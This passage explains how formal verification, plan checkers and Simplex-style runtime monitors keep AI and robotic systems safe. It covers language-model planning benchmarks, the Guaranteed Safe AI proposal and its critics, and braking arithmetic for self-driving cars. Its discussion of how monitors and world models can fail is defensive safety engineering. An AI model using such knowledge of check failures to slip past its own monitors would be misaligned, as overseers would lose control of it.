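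Kambhampati and colleagues reported that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked without help, averaged over several kinds of problem. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from a checker, it solved 82% of Blocks World problems and 70% of package-delivery problems. When they replaced the names of the actions and objects with misleading ones, it solved only about 10% even with feedback, because the checker could reject bad plans but couldn't make the model propose good ones.

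Later results have weakened the claim that language models can't plan. Later in 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati found that o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, solved 97.8% of Blocks World problems by itself and 52.8% of versions with misleading names. In a 2025 comparison by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, GPT-5 did about as well as LAMA, a strong conventional planning program, on standard problems. Disguising the names still made GPT-5's results worse, but by less than with earlier models.

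A checker adds less to the success rate as models improve, but it is still needed when a bad plan could hurt someone. A model that solves 97.8% of problems still fails on about one in 45. With a checker, the robot asks for another plan or does nothing instead of carrying out the bad one.

However, the checker can only compare a plan with a description of the world. If the description leaves out that a shelf can hold only 10 kg, the checker will approve a plan that puts 20 kg on it.

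### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed extending this kind of proof to AI systems in general. Their approach combines a mathematical world model, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may put an upper bound on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

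RSS is a small example. Its world model is the assumptions about response times and braking, its specification is that the car must not hit the car in front, and its proof is the induction. Shields and plan checkers have the same three components. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to build these components for much more capable systems in much more complicated settings, where the world model will be much harder to write.

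Errors in the world model can add far more risk than the proof itself allows. Suppose a proof limits the chance of a serious accident to one in a million if the world model is accurate, and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. The overall chance of a serious accident could then be as high as 1.0001%. Lowering the proof's limit to one in a billion would hardly change this.

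Andrew Dickson made this objection in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that a proof is about symbols, and that a strong guarantee about the physical world would need an accurate model of it and detailed measurements of its starting state. He considered neither feasible for systems as complicated as human bodies.

One reply is that a world model only needs limits that reality stays within, not exact predictions. RSS assumes that the front car won't brake harder than a set value, without predicting when it will brake. Designers can treat sensors the same way. If they know that the measured gap is never wrong by more than 10 m, they can subtract 10 m from every reading. The false reading of 45 m then becomes 35 m, which correctly fails the check. The drawback is that the car must keep a measured gap of at least 50.4 m, even when its reading is accurate.

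This reply works well for following distances, but less well for the child behind the van. To be sure of not hitting a child who might run out at any moment, the car may have to be able to stop within about a metre. With a response time of 0.3 s and braking of 7.5 m/s², it could drive past the van at no more than 2.2 m/s, or 8 km/h. The same limit would apply at every parked vehicle that could hide a child. Designers who allow a higher speed are accepting some risk, and to prove how large it is they need data on how often children run out. It is also hard to prove a limit on a learned detector's errors, because errors measured on old streets may not hold on new ones.

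The system can also compare the world model's predictions with what actually happens and switch to a safe backup when they disagree. This is Simplex again, with the monitor checking the world model's accuracy. It helps if the disagreement shows up early and stopping is safe. A robot arm can usually stop safely, but a car in fast traffic may not be able to. If a child appears 5 m ahead of the car, the system gets no earlier warning that the model was wrong.

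*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) accepts that completely verifying realistic systems with learned parts is still out of reach, and uses a Simplex design to protect them while they run. Engineers prove what they can about the backup controller and the safety limits, and use failures found in testing to decide when the monitor should switch to the backup.
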